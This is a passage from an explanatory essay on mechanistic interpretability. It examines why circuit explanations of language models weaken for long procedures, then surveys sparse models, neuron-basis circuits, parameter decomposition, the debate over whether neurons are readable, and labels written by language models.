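The longest sequences researchers have causally tested within one forward pass have about four dependent steps in pretrained language models, and about six in the small model that climbs trees. In 2026, the evaluation organisation METR was measuring AI systems on tasks that take skilled people hours. Hours of human work don't convert directly into dependent steps, since some of the work may be recall or could run in parallel, but these tasks are still far longer than anything researchers have traced. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) still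 describes circuit tracing as "labor-intensive and limited to individual examples".

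## Why do circuit explanations weaken as circuits grow?

Longer chains of dependent steps are hard to trace partly because the tools are limited, and better searches and tests could help with that. Part of the difficulty comes from the models themselves and would remain even with unlimited computing power. Most of the evidence doesn't separate these two causes.

### The number of paths

A path runs from the embedding to the logits. In each layer, information can bypass the attention part or enter one of the $H$ heads through its query, key or value, which makes $1 + 3H$ options. It can then bypass the MLP or pass through it, which doubles the options. A model with $L$ layers therefore has

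$$\big(2\,(1+3H)\big)^L$$

paths, before we count the token positions that each path could visit. With 12 heads per layer, the numbers are:

| | Two layers | Twelve layers (GPT-2 small) |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP matrices | 28 | 168 |
| Direct connections | 606 | 32,491 |
| Paths from input to output | 5,476 | $2.7 \times 10^{22}$ |

The first row follows Zhang and colleagues, who count each MLP as two matrices. Doubling the number of heads in GPT-2 small would multiply the number of paths by about 3,500, and doubling the number of layers would square it.

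Algorithms such as ACDC can check 32,491 connections one at a time, but $10^{22}$ paths are too many to check. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) leaves path-by-path tests out of its experiments because they are so often intractable, even though causal scrubbing, one of the more rigorous tests, relies on them.

Researchers can avoid most of this work by following only the important connections, as Wang and colleagues did when they worked backwards from the name movers. If each component has three important incoming connections, a chain of four components has 81 paths to examine, and a chain of ten has 59,049. This shortcut assumes that the ignored paths have little combined effect. If a million paths each added 0.000003 to the lead of "Mary", together they would add 3, which is most of that lead, but testing each path separately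 would not reveal their combined effect.

### Errors over many steps

Suppose an explanation describes each step of a procedure correctly on 95% of prompts. If the errors are independent, it describes a whole procedure of three steps correctly on 86% of prompts, because $0.95^3 \approx 0.86$. For ten steps the figure is 60%, and for 30 steps it is 21%. To describe all 30 steps correctly on 95% of prompts, the explanation would need to describe each step correctly on 99.8% of them.

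Independence is often a bad assumption, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Steps | Errors fall on different prompts | Independent errors | Errors fall on the same prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 85% | 86% | 95% |
| 10 | 50% | 60% | 95% |
| 30 | 0% | 21% | 95% |

If the explanation of each step fails on a different 5% of prompts, then by the twentieth step every prompt has had a failure. If the explanations all fail on the same 5%, perhaps because the model handles those prompts in another way, the share of prompts with a failure stays at 5% however long the chain is.

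The name circuit offers some evidence that errors cluster. Its scores vary widely between prompts, and Miller and colleagues found that the middle half could span as much as 50 percentage points. The circuit also matches the model better when the repeated name comes first ("John and Mary … John") than when it comes second. Very high scores on some prompts offset very low ones on others, so the average overstates how well the circuit explains a typical prompt. However, these scores are for the whole circuit, so they don't show how errors at one step relate to errors at the next.

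A later step may not use the detail that the explanation got wrong, so the final prediction can still be correct. But in the transcoder models of Claude, discrepancies compounded from layer to layer. Instead of multiplying scores for single steps, researchers can measure the combined error directly by changing an early result and checking the final answer, as they did when they swapped Texas for California. This measures the error only for the prompts they try.

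### Scores that depend on the test

The name circuit's original faithfulness score of 87% comes from one way of testing it. Miller and colleagues identify six choices behind such a score: how finely to divide the model, whether to ablate components or connections, what to replace them with, at which token positions, whether to remove information or restore it, and whether to do this inside or outside the circuit. They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made all the same choices.

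They then tested the name circuit in several ways without changing the circuit or the model. Ablating connections instead of whole components raised the score substantially. Replacing outputs with those from another prompt instead of an average lowered it, although the difference was not statistically significant for connections. Ablating at every token position also lowered it. Some combinations gave scores below 0%, meaning the circuit ranked the wrong name above the right one, and others gave scores above 100%. The test that best matches Wang and colleagues' claim ablated separate connections at specific positions, and its median score was well over 100%.

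The score even depends on the order of averaging and dividing. Suppose the full model's lead is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's lead is 3 and 1. Averaging the leads first gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 138%. With the second method, a prompt on which the full model has almost no lead can produce an enormous score, and Miller and colleagues saw outliers in the tens of thousands of percent.

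When a circuit is a set of connections, its measured accuracy also depends on which connections the evaluation keeps. If a search selects one connection out of an attention head, the evaluation can keep only that connection or everything the head sends to later layers. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found that keeping everything raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

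Part of this instability disappears when researchers state the task precisely. ACDC seemed to do poorly on compiled models when it used contrast activations, but Conmy and colleagues had compared its results with the correct circuits under zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation to search for the circuit and to define the correct one, all three search methods they tested recovered the circuits of two compiled models perfectly.

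Zero ablation of the name circuit tests both how the model decides to produce a name and how it chooses between names. Replacing activations with their average over sentences with other names tests only the choice between names. Both tests are reasonable, but their scores aren't comparable. In a long procedure, researchers have to decide what to test at every step, since each step may need its own contrast prompt and token positions.

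### Many circuits for one behaviour

Even with a fixed test, several circuits can pass. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a toy example with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1, and six components:

| Components | Value |
|---|---|
| $v_1$ | $x_2$ |
| $v_2$ and $v_3$ | $x_1$ |
| $v_4$ and $v_5$ | 1 if $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ, otherwise 0 |
| $v_6$ | 0 |

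The network outputs 1 if an odd number of components equal 1. The duplicates cancel, so the output is always $x_2$. Of the 64 subsets of components, 16 give this output on every input, and five of those have no unnecessary components. One is $v_1$ alone, which passes $x_2$ on. The other four each pair a copy of $x_1$ with a component that compares the inputs, and reconstruct $x_2$ from the two.

Méloux and colleagues (2025) looked for this problem in small trained networks by exhaustively listing the possible explanations. According to Makou and colleagues, several circuits, interpretations and causal alignments met the usual standards at the same time. More than one algorithm can therefore pass every interchange intervention on the same network.

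Makou and colleagues then studied non-uniqueness in language models, using the task of continuing a repeated sequence, as induction heads do. They drew the tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common in the training data, and from a control sample. They ran ACDC three times per condition on each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

The circuits differed between bands, and those for rare tokens were larger. But they also differed between repeated runs on the same band.

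The functional tests gave no reliable evidence that the models copy rare and common tokens in different ways, despite the differences between bands. Connections found only for one band also helped with the others. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections common to most bands recovered at least 99% of circuit performance, and swapping activations between bands showed that the model's internal representations were interchangeable too.

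To check that their method could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and recall a memorised answer after another. The method found separate circuits that also behaved differently. In the copying experiment, however, it could reliably detect an advantage only if it was at least about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. It also did not compare individual features or token positions.

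For copying, the variety seems to lie mostly in how ACDC chooses among redundant connections. Makou and colleagues suggest repeating the search and keeping the connections that most runs select. This doesn't help when rival explanations describe different algorithms. We could accept any explanation that lets us predict and control the model, but rival explanations can give the same predictions on ordinary inputs and different predictions about interventions. In the toy network, removing $v_2$ changes the output whenever $x_1$ is 1, which we couldn't tell from the circuit with only $v_1$.

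Redundancy at each step multiplies the number of circuits that could explain a longer procedure. If each of ten steps can use either of two interchangeable sets of connections, 1,024 circuits are equally faithful for the whole procedure.

### The cost of finding a small circuit

Small circuits are easier to understand, so researchers generally prefer them. The toy network shows why the smallest circuit is hard to find. A search that removes one component at a time deletes $v_6$ and then stops, because removing any one of the remaining five changes the output. It returns those five components, although $v_1$ alone would be enough.

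*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) proves that many searches for circuits are NP-hard for MLPs. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Many of these searches stay hard in shallow networks, and accepting an approximate answer doesn't generally make them easy.

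Weaker guarantees require less computation. In the table, $n$ is the number of parts in the model, and the last column sets $n$ to 32,491, the number of connections in GPT-2 small.

| Guarantee | Meaning | Toy example | Tests, in order of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular part breaks the circuit | $v_1$ to $v_5$ | $\log n$, or 15 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it | $v_1, v_2, v_3$ | $n^2$, or 1 billion |
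| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of parts breaks it | $v_2, v_4$ | Depends on the circuit |
| Cardinally minimal | No smaller circuit works | $v_1$ | $2^n$ if we try every subset |

Adolfi and colleagues introduced the guarantee that takes the least computation, and Hadad and colleagues added intermediate ones. The strength of a search's guarantee depends on monotonicity, meaning that adding parts to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. If monotonicity holds, every locally minimal circuit is also subset-minimal. Suppose we could remove a group of parts and keep the circuit faithful. We could then put back all but one of them and it would still be faithful, so that one part could have been removed alone, which local minimality rules out. The toy network lacks monotonicity, because adding $v_2$ to $v_1$ gives wrong answers. Language models may often lack it too, since they contain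 components that work against each other, such as the negative name movers.

A problem that is hard in the worst case may still be manageable in practice. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) describes Blum and Rivest's 1992 proof that, for a network with just two hidden units and one output unit, deciding whether any weights classify a given set of examples correctly is NP-complete. Yet people routinely train far larger networks. Circuits in trained models may likewise be easier to find than in the cases a hardness proof covers. The analogy is imperfect because anyone who trains a network can measure its accuracy on new examples, while a researcher with a faithful circuit usually can't tell how much smaller it could be.

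Hadad and colleagues show that useful guarantees are possible for some real networks. They join a network to a copy of its circuit and feed both the same input. A neural network verifier then bounds how much their outputs can differ across a continuous region of inputs, instead of testing samples from it. On standard vision models, this method found circuits with much stronger guarantees than ordinary searches did. But each test now requires solving a verification problem, so running the many tests needed for even a locally minimal circuit would be impractical at the scale of GPT-2 small.

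### Recurring circuits and specific circuits

A circuit that explains how a model does a task should recur across examples and differ from the circuits for unrelated tasks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) tested both properties in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. The six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, the name task, multiple-choice questions about colours, and two sets of school science questions.

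For each of 1,000 examples per task, they scored every head and MLP with edge attribution patching with integrated gradients and kept the top 10%. The task's circuit was the set of components kept for at least half of the examples. They repeated the procedure with single MLP neurons, and with a second scoring method called relevance patching.

| | Share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task circuit (median) | Extra harm from disabling a task's own circuit instead of another task's |
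|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs, integrated gradients | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLPs, relevance patching | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons, integrated gradients | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons, relevance patching | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and MLPs recur, but they are hardly specific to their task. Neurons form task-specific circuits that seldom recur, and sparse autoencoder features behaved much like neurons in the one model where they were tested. One exception was the neuron circuit for the name task, because disabling it didn't lower accuracy on that task at all. Another was the addition circuit of heads and MLPs. Disabling the components that appeared only in that circuit removed 95% of the model's accuracy on addition and 25% on other tasks.

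The low specificity may be largely due to the size of the units. The smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, has 234 components, 26 of them MLPs, so the top 10% contains 23 components. With integrated gradients, the circuits in the two Gemma models consisted almost entirely of MLPs. Any two sets of 23 MLPs chosen from 26 share at least 20, however different the tasks are. In one Llama model, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of them MLPs.

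Li and Subramani therefore warn against concluding, as some researchers had, that circuits with shared components also share an algorithm. Merullo and colleagues had better evidence than overlap alone for their claim about the name and colour tasks. The name circuit's S-inhibition heads normally give no useful signal in the colour task, but making them steer the mover heads that both circuits share corrected many wrong answers. Li and Subramani add that overlap may be an advantage if models build general operations and reuse them.

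The circuits also depended on the scoring method. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, measured as the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Circuits for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56, when both were found with integrated gradients.

### The same algorithm in larger circuits

Tigges and colleagues' work on Pythia models supports a more optimistic view, because the algorithm for the name task persisted when individual heads changed. In a 160-million-parameter model, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens of training and abruptly stopped acting as one after 30 billion, but the model continued to do the task.

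To measure whether the algorithm had changed, the researchers compared the effect of ablating the heads assigned to a step with the effect of ablating all the heads that could influence that step. After the circuit had formed, ablating the assigned heads generally produced more than 50% of the full effect, and more than 70% for the heads that produce the answer. The main roles therefore persist, but up to half the effect at some steps may come from heads that the description doesn't mention.

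The circuits also tended to grow with the models. Tigges and colleagues looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of performance on each of four tasks. The correlation between model size and the number of components in the circuit was 0.9 for the greater-than task, 0.72 for the name task and for matching verbs to subjects, and 0.6 for choosing pronouns. These figures come from a handful of models in one family. All four tasks are simple enough for small models, and the researchers caution that harder tasks may allow a greater variety of algorithms.

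These results are compatible with those of Li and Subramani, because a model can keep the same sequence of roles for one task while relying on MLPs that it also needs for every other task. In a search through a road network, the next step depends on earlier results, so we should expect different components to matter on different inputs even if the algorithm never changes. Li and Subramani suggest that a circuit might need to be a "soft" or "fuzzy" subgraph that varies between inputs. Researchers would then also have to explain what determines which version the model uses.

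### What better tools could change

Results on compiled models suggest that the instability of faithfulness scores is mainly a problem with the tools. The amount of computation needed to search for circuits is also a limitation of the tools, although no algorithm can search efficiently in the worst case if the usual assumptions about NP-hardness are right. Another limitation of the tools is that transcoders can be unfaithful, skipping steps that the original model performs.

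The number of paths depends on the model's depth, but it is a problem only for methods that analyse each path separately. A method that detected the same operation in many places could describe many paths at once.

Redundancy is a property of the models. Better sampling can make repeated runs of ACDC more consistent, but the models will still have backup heads and more than one route for the same step. The differences between runs on the Pythia models probably come from both the models and the search. The models contain redundant connections, and because the search removes connections one at a time, which ones remain depends on how it runs.

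Errors that cluster on certain prompts are harder to classify. The description may leave out part of one mechanism, or the model may switch between mechanisms. Researchers can distinguish these cases by examining the failures separately. If a revised description accounts for the failures and still fits the other prompts as well as before, the original left out part of the mechanism. If the failures require a different circuit that also behaves differently under intervention, as the two cues did in the control experiment, the model uses more than one mechanism, and a complete explanation has to include them all.

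## Can sparser models, better units or automation make long procedures traceable?

Ordinary trained models have redundant routes and shared components, so one remedy is to train a different kind of model. Gao and colleagues, who found the bracket-counting circuit, force almost all of a model's weights to be zero. Other researchers keep ordinary models and look for better units for describing them, or use language models to write the descriptions.

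### Training with few connections

The sparse models have a design similar to GPT-2's. After every training step, the training procedure keeps only the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. The share of weights it keeps starts at 100% and falls gradually until, in the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few entries of the residual stream, which makes it hard for the model to spread one concept over many neurons.

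To find a circuit, Gao and colleagues prune the model with a learned mask. Each node is a single neuron, a single channel of an attention head, or a single entry of the residual stream that a layer reads or writes, so nodes are much smaller than whole heads. Each edge is one nonzero weight. They freeze each removed node at its average over the training data. The target loss is 0.15, at which the model typically gives the right completion a probability of about 86%.

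Across 20 simple coding tasks, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well. Deleting only the circuit's nodes severely damaged performance, so the nodes were necessary as well as sufficient. Making a model wider without adding nonzero weights improved its predictions and made its circuits smaller.

### Closing quotes and remembering types

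In one task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and takes two steps:

1. In the first layer's MLP, one neuron detects opening quotation marks of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first neuron as its key and the second as its value. The query at the last token is always positive, so the head attends to the opening mark and copies its type.

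Suppose the opening quotation mark gets an attention score of 6 and 19 other tokens each get 0. The mark then receives about 96% of the attention. If the value is 1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, the head writes 0.96 or −0.96, and the sign determines which mark the model produces.

The circuit for tracking a variable's type is closer to a procedure with intermediate results. The code sets a variable called "current" to either an empty set or an empty string. When the name appears again later, the model has to follow it with ".add" for a set or "+=" for a string.

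1. A head in the fifth layer copies the name "current" to the position of the value that follows it.
2. When the name appears again, a head in the seventh layer searches for a position that holds this name. It finds the value and copies its type to the end.

These are the same two steps as in an induction circuit, where one head stores what came before and another matches it.

Gao and colleagues chose three circuits to interpret because they looked simple, and spent about one researcher-day on each. They are confident about the quote circuit and reasonably confident about bracket counting, but they say only that they believe the model follows their two-step account of types.

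The surrounding connections also matter for longer procedures, where researchers may not know the steps in advance. The main parts of the quote circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which the circuit uses 9. Gao and colleagues think someone could trace this circuit by following these connections without knowing the task. The main parts of the type circuit have 100 connections, and those of a simplified bracket circuit have 283. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could easily trace either circuit without examples of the task.

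Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues have not been able to scale them beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters while keeping the circuits interpretable. They think the method is unlikely ever to produce a frontier model, and they expect the circuits for complex behaviour to be extremely large even if everything goes well.

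They have therefore tried to explain an existing dense model by training a sparse model alongside it, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at each layer. In one test, they changed the sparse model's quote-type channel as if a double-quoted string were single-quoted, then translated the change into the dense model. The dense model's probability of writing a single quotation mark rose steeply. A similar test on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a smaller effect. The results are preliminary, and because training pushes the two models to match, they don't show that a sparse model trained separately would have learned the dense model's circuits.

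### Does pruning find the model's own circuit?

A replication in February 2026 trained sparse models on simple English stories. It confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits than a dense model, but found several signs that the pruned circuits work differently from the full model.

Pruning found a circuit even for a nonsense task. In the ordinary version of the task, the model completes a phrase with "he" after a male name or "she" after a female one. The nonsense version replaces "he" with "is" and "she" with "when". Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that got the nonsense version right more than 95% of the time, while the ordinary version needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss. Because the model had no reason to learn the nonsense rule, the search must have assembled the circuit from parts that normally do other things.

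Pruning also changed what some parts did. One head attended strongly to the name in the full model but spread its attention evenly in the pruned one. It still worked because the circuit kept only value channels active on names. One node was positive for male names in the full model and negative for female names in the pruned one.

Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which should continue with "him". The two names had opposite genders in all the sentences used for pruning, so a circuit could choose the pronoun by matching the first name's gender or by taking the opposite of the second's. Only the first rule works when both names have the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of same-gender sentences, so it can't have relied mainly on the second rule. But many of the 77 pruning runs that reached the target loss produced circuits that got almost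 all of these sentences wrong.

The replication set removed nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues set them to their averages. Its author acknowledges that using averages might have given more faithful circuits, although those circuits would have needed about 100 nodes for a task as simple as choosing a pronoun. The findings are evidence against the pruning method, not against sparse training. They are less of a problem for the bracket circuit, because Gao and colleagues used it to predict errors that they then found in the full, unpruned model.

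In reply, a researcher who works on decomposing models' weights pointed to a more general weakness. If a search can delete many nodes at once, it can choose a set whose effects cancel. Suppose a circuit omits one node that adds 3 to the right answer's lead and another that subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the lead unchanged, so the circuit passes, but removing only one changes the lead by 3. The researcher proposed removing random subsets of the supposedly irrelevant nodes, or subsets chosen to do as much damage as possible.

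In the toy network that Hadad and colleagues built, the circuit with $v_1$ alone passes the usual test, but removing any one of $v_2$, $v_3$, $v_4$ or $v_5$ sometimes makes the output wrong. The stricter test therefore rejects that circuit and accepts the one that keeps all five components.

Stricter tests may therefore produce larger circuits, and it is unknown whether the 16-fold advantage of sparse models would hold under these tests. The adversary also needs limits, because it could otherwise break a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise. One proposed limit is to make it choose a single set of nodes for a whole batch of inputs rather than one for each input.

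### Circuits of single neurons

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders became common because researchers thought ordinary neurons were too hard to interpret. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier comparisons put neurons at a disadvantage.

An MLP computes its neurons' activations, then multiplies them by a matrix that mixes them into the residual stream. Earlier studies had compared autoencoder features with the mixed outputs. When Arora and colleagues used the activations instead, the circuits became about 100 times smaller. They also switched to scoring the neurons with relevance patching, one of the two methods in Li and Subramani's study. It freezes the attention shares, the normalisation and part of each neuron's nonlinearity at their values on the prompt, so one backward pass gives all the scores. Their version of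 integrated gradients needed ten passes.

With both changes, neuron circuits were about as small as autoencoder circuits. On a test of subject-verb agreement, about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B gave almost perfect faithfulness, and without them the model lost nearly all of its ability to choose the right verb form. The test includes sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the verb has to agree with "athlete", not "managers". Neurons are also part of the model itself, so neuron circuits don't have the reconstruction errors that transcoders introduce.

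The connections between neurons are less manageable. Starting from the 1,000 most important neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness. For comparison, the quote circuit in the sparse model has nine connections.

They then traced the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The method selected 257 neurons, of which the researchers chose 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, including neurons for Dallas, for Texas and for naming a capital. The researchers multiplied each group's activations by a constant. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states, as it had in Claude. Changing any one of the groups changed the top answer, except the group for the general idea of a state.

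In most of 50 similar questions, changing a single neuron for naming capitals made the model answer with the state instead of its capital. The same intermediate step appears in another model, with other units, so it is less likely to be a product of Claude's transcoder. But the six-group account leaves out 234 of the 257 neurons. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

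*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) searches for small groups of neurons that support the same computation on many prompts, without choosing a task first. It found thousands of groups in Llama-3.1-8B, for behaviours such as grammatical agreement, copying and arithmetic. Groups of at most 128 neurons passed tests of necessity and sufficiency on 10.3% of new prompts. A group only had to pass in one layer to count, so these successes don't explain how the model carries a result through a chain of layers.

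### Splitting the weights into parts

Parameter decomposition looks for simpler units in the weights instead of the activations. It writes a model's weights as a sum of components and tries to make only a few of them matter on any one input. A small matrix shows the idea:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1.5&1.5\\1.5&1.5\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0.5&-0.5\\-0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

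The first component on the right responds only to the sum of the two inputs, and the second only to their difference. For the input (1, 1), the second component contributes nothing, so we can remove it and still get the right output, (3, 3). For (1, −1), we can remove the first. Both inputs use all four of the original weights, so looking at the weights alone would not show that each input needs only one component.

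Researchers have tried several ways of deciding which components matter. Recent versions of the method remove random sets of the supposedly irrelevant components during training, and later versions remove sets chosen by an adversary. The same group of researchers recommended this test for circuits in sparse models.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, point out that the components found by decomposition might reflect the objective used to find them more than the model's own computation. Decomposition also still requires careful pruning. The researcher who criticised pruning in sparse models had seen similar problems in graphs built from decomposed language models.

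### Are ordinary neurons readable?

In his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the confusing neurons in InceptionV1. He is rejecting one of the best-known conclusions of *Zoom In*, a paper he helped write. Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, calls the essay a working hypothesis.

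His main example is the neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. He thinks it detects a pointed, V-like shape. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. These extra cases matter because almost any two things have something in common, so a description invented after seeing the examples should also predict new ones.

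Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron gradually acquires related meanings. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". If Cammarata is right, we can work out why a neuron's meanings belong together, whereas under superposition they may be unrelated.

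In 2023, Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. In the essay, he now judges that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. For Qwen3-32B, he counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". He preliminarily estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

With a sample of 500, random error would shift the 70% by only about 4 percentage points in either direction, but a stricter or looser definition of "one main meaning" could shift it much more. Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, also warns against treating the figures as a rise from 1.7% to 90%, because they aren't comparable. The lower figure comes from GPT-2 XL and 2023 tools, and the higher one from a different model and newer tools.

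Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the definition is too loose and that several of the examples still have unrelated meanings. In IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, he calls the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". OpenAI employees were among the most enthusiastic readers. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI had recently discussed acquiring Goodfire or partnering with it.

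*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper that Cammarata promised, appeared on 10 November. It reports that neurons are sparse, can be described concisely and behave predictably. It groups the small circuits around a neuron into "modes", which allows one neuron to have several uses. For example, a neuron for Colorado also has a rare mode for tornadoes. As a control, the paper compares neurons with random directions in the activations. If random directions had equally good descriptions, the descriptions would be little evidence that neurons are the right units.

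Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers outside Goodfire, provide further evidence in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for both the author of the fourth Gospel and the password-cracking tool John the Ripper. These inputs seem unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" for both. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

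Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which would make a result easier to follow from one layer to the next. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact. This supports Cammarata's view that neurons are more readable than researchers had thought, although it doesn't confirm his estimate of 90%.

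### From readable neurons to readable procedures

Readable neurons don't necessarily let us predict a model's behavior. Nikankin and colleagues found simple rules for most of the neurons important for arithmetic in Llama3-8B, but these rules don't reliably predict which sums the model gets wrong, because they don't describe how the neurons' contributions add up.

Nanda also points out that a neuron for pointed objects may look harmless but could have a different significance when active together with a neuron for something unrelated, such as socks. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, which form about 47 billion pairs. Most pairs probably have no special meaning, but we can't identify the exceptions from descriptions of single neurons.

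MLP neurons also don't move information between positions. In the model that finds paths through trees, we could know what every MLP neuron represents and still not know which edge an attention head will look up at the fourth step. Kamath and colleagues' method of breaking attention scores down into contributions from pairs of features could in principle use neurons instead, but it would face the same large number of combinations.

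Cammarata is more optimistic because he thinks each explained neuron limits what its neighbours could be doing, as an answer in a crossword limits the answers that cross it. Explaining a whole network might therefore be easier than explaining one behaviour in isolation. We could test this by hiding the description of a neuron in the middle of a chain and trying to predict its activations from the described neurons before it. If such predictions stayed accurate over many layers, readable neurons would help us follow long procedures. If they quickly became unreliable, the descriptions would be useful labels but would not explain how the steps fit together.

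### Labels written by language models

Nobody can label millions of neurons or weights by hand, so researchers increasingly use language models to do it. The descriptions that Arora and colleagues used came from an earlier project in which a model wrote 20 candidate descriptions for each neuron. Another model then tried to predict the neuron's activations from each description, and the researchers kept the one that gave the best predictions. In a follow-up called ADAG, Arora and colleagues automated the description of whole attribution graphs, including the grouping of neurons, which they had done by hand for Dallas and Texas.

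Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim apply the idea to single weights. They ask when a weight matters, without first choosing a task:

1. They set one weight to zero and record where in a collection of texts the model's predictions change most.
2. They show these places, with eight tokens of context on each side, to a language model. It writes a short computer program that should return "true" wherever the weight matters.
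3. They generate 100 such programs and score each one by switching the weight on only where the program returns "true", and then only where it returns "false".
4. They test the best program on text that the language model hasn't seen.

Let $L_0$ be the original model's loss, $L_{\text{off}}$ the loss with the weight removed everywhere, and $L_p$ the loss with the weight active only where the program $p$ returns "true". The share of the weight's effect that the program recovers is

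$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{L_p - L_0}{L_{\text{off}} - L_0}$$

The inverse score is the same calculation for the positions where the program returns "false". Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.00040. If restoring it at the "true" positions leaves an increase of only 0.00004, the recovery is 0.90. If restoring it at the "false" positions leaves an increase of 0.00038, the inverse score is 0.05. To pass, a program needs a recovery of at least 0.75 and an inverse score of at most 0.25. It must also return "true" at no more than half of all positions, since a program that always returned "true" would recover the whole effect without explaining anything.

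The researchers tested a small Pythia model, a sparse and a dense model from the February replication, and the sparse model that Gao and colleagues trained on code. The table shows the percentage of sampled nonzero weights that passed. The strictest test required a program's average score over ten new sets of text to be reliably high.

| Model | Same text | New text | Strictest test |
|---|---|---|---|
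| Sparse, code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia, 70 million parameters | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The advantage of sparse models grows as the test gets stricter. In the sparse models, 85–90% of the variation in scores between weights was stable across texts, compared with 47% in Pythia, so many of Pythia's apparent successes depended on the choice of text. Another version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, reports rates of 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones. These figures match the less strict test on new text. The choice of language model changed the rates by up to about 30 percentage points but did not change the order of the four models.

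Some of the labels are very precise. One weight in the code model matters at the words "import" and "from", and its program recovered essentially all of its effect. In another case, the programs for a neuron's nine input weights distinguished one-, two- and three-digit numbers. The neuron as a whole seemed to detect digits, so a single label for it would have missed this distinction.

More important for long procedures, none of the programs kept track of a changing state, such as whether the current position is inside an open string. Most check a single token, and even the longer ones rarely look beyond two or three neighbouring tokens. The researchers acknowledge that this kind of program can't easily express conditions that involve a changing state, so a weight that depends on one would count as uninterpretable even if it had a simple role. Their labels also identify when a weight matters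 but not what it computes. They suggest testing next on larger sparse models that perform several steps.

### Writing the procedure into the weights

Another approach, which Tracr also takes, is to build a model from a known procedure instead of recovering the procedure from a trained model. In November 2026, researchers reported that language models could themselves write transformer weights for 17 tasks. If people can check these weights, they could test tracing methods on known procedures without designing each model by hand.

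For long procedures, a looped transformer runs the same layers repeatedly instead of once. A design from August 2026 uses this to evaluate Boolean formulas with any depth of nesting. These formulas combine true and false values with operations such as "and" and "or".

A simple way to evaluate a formula in a loop is to calculate, in each pass, every part whose inputs are already known. Take "(1 and 0) or (not (0 and 1))", where 1 means true and 0 means false:

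| Pass | Parts calculated | Formula afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "1 and 0" is 0, and "0 and 1" is 0 | 0 or (not 0) |
| 2 | "not 0" is 1 | 0 or 1 |
| 3 | "0 or 1" is 1 | 1 |

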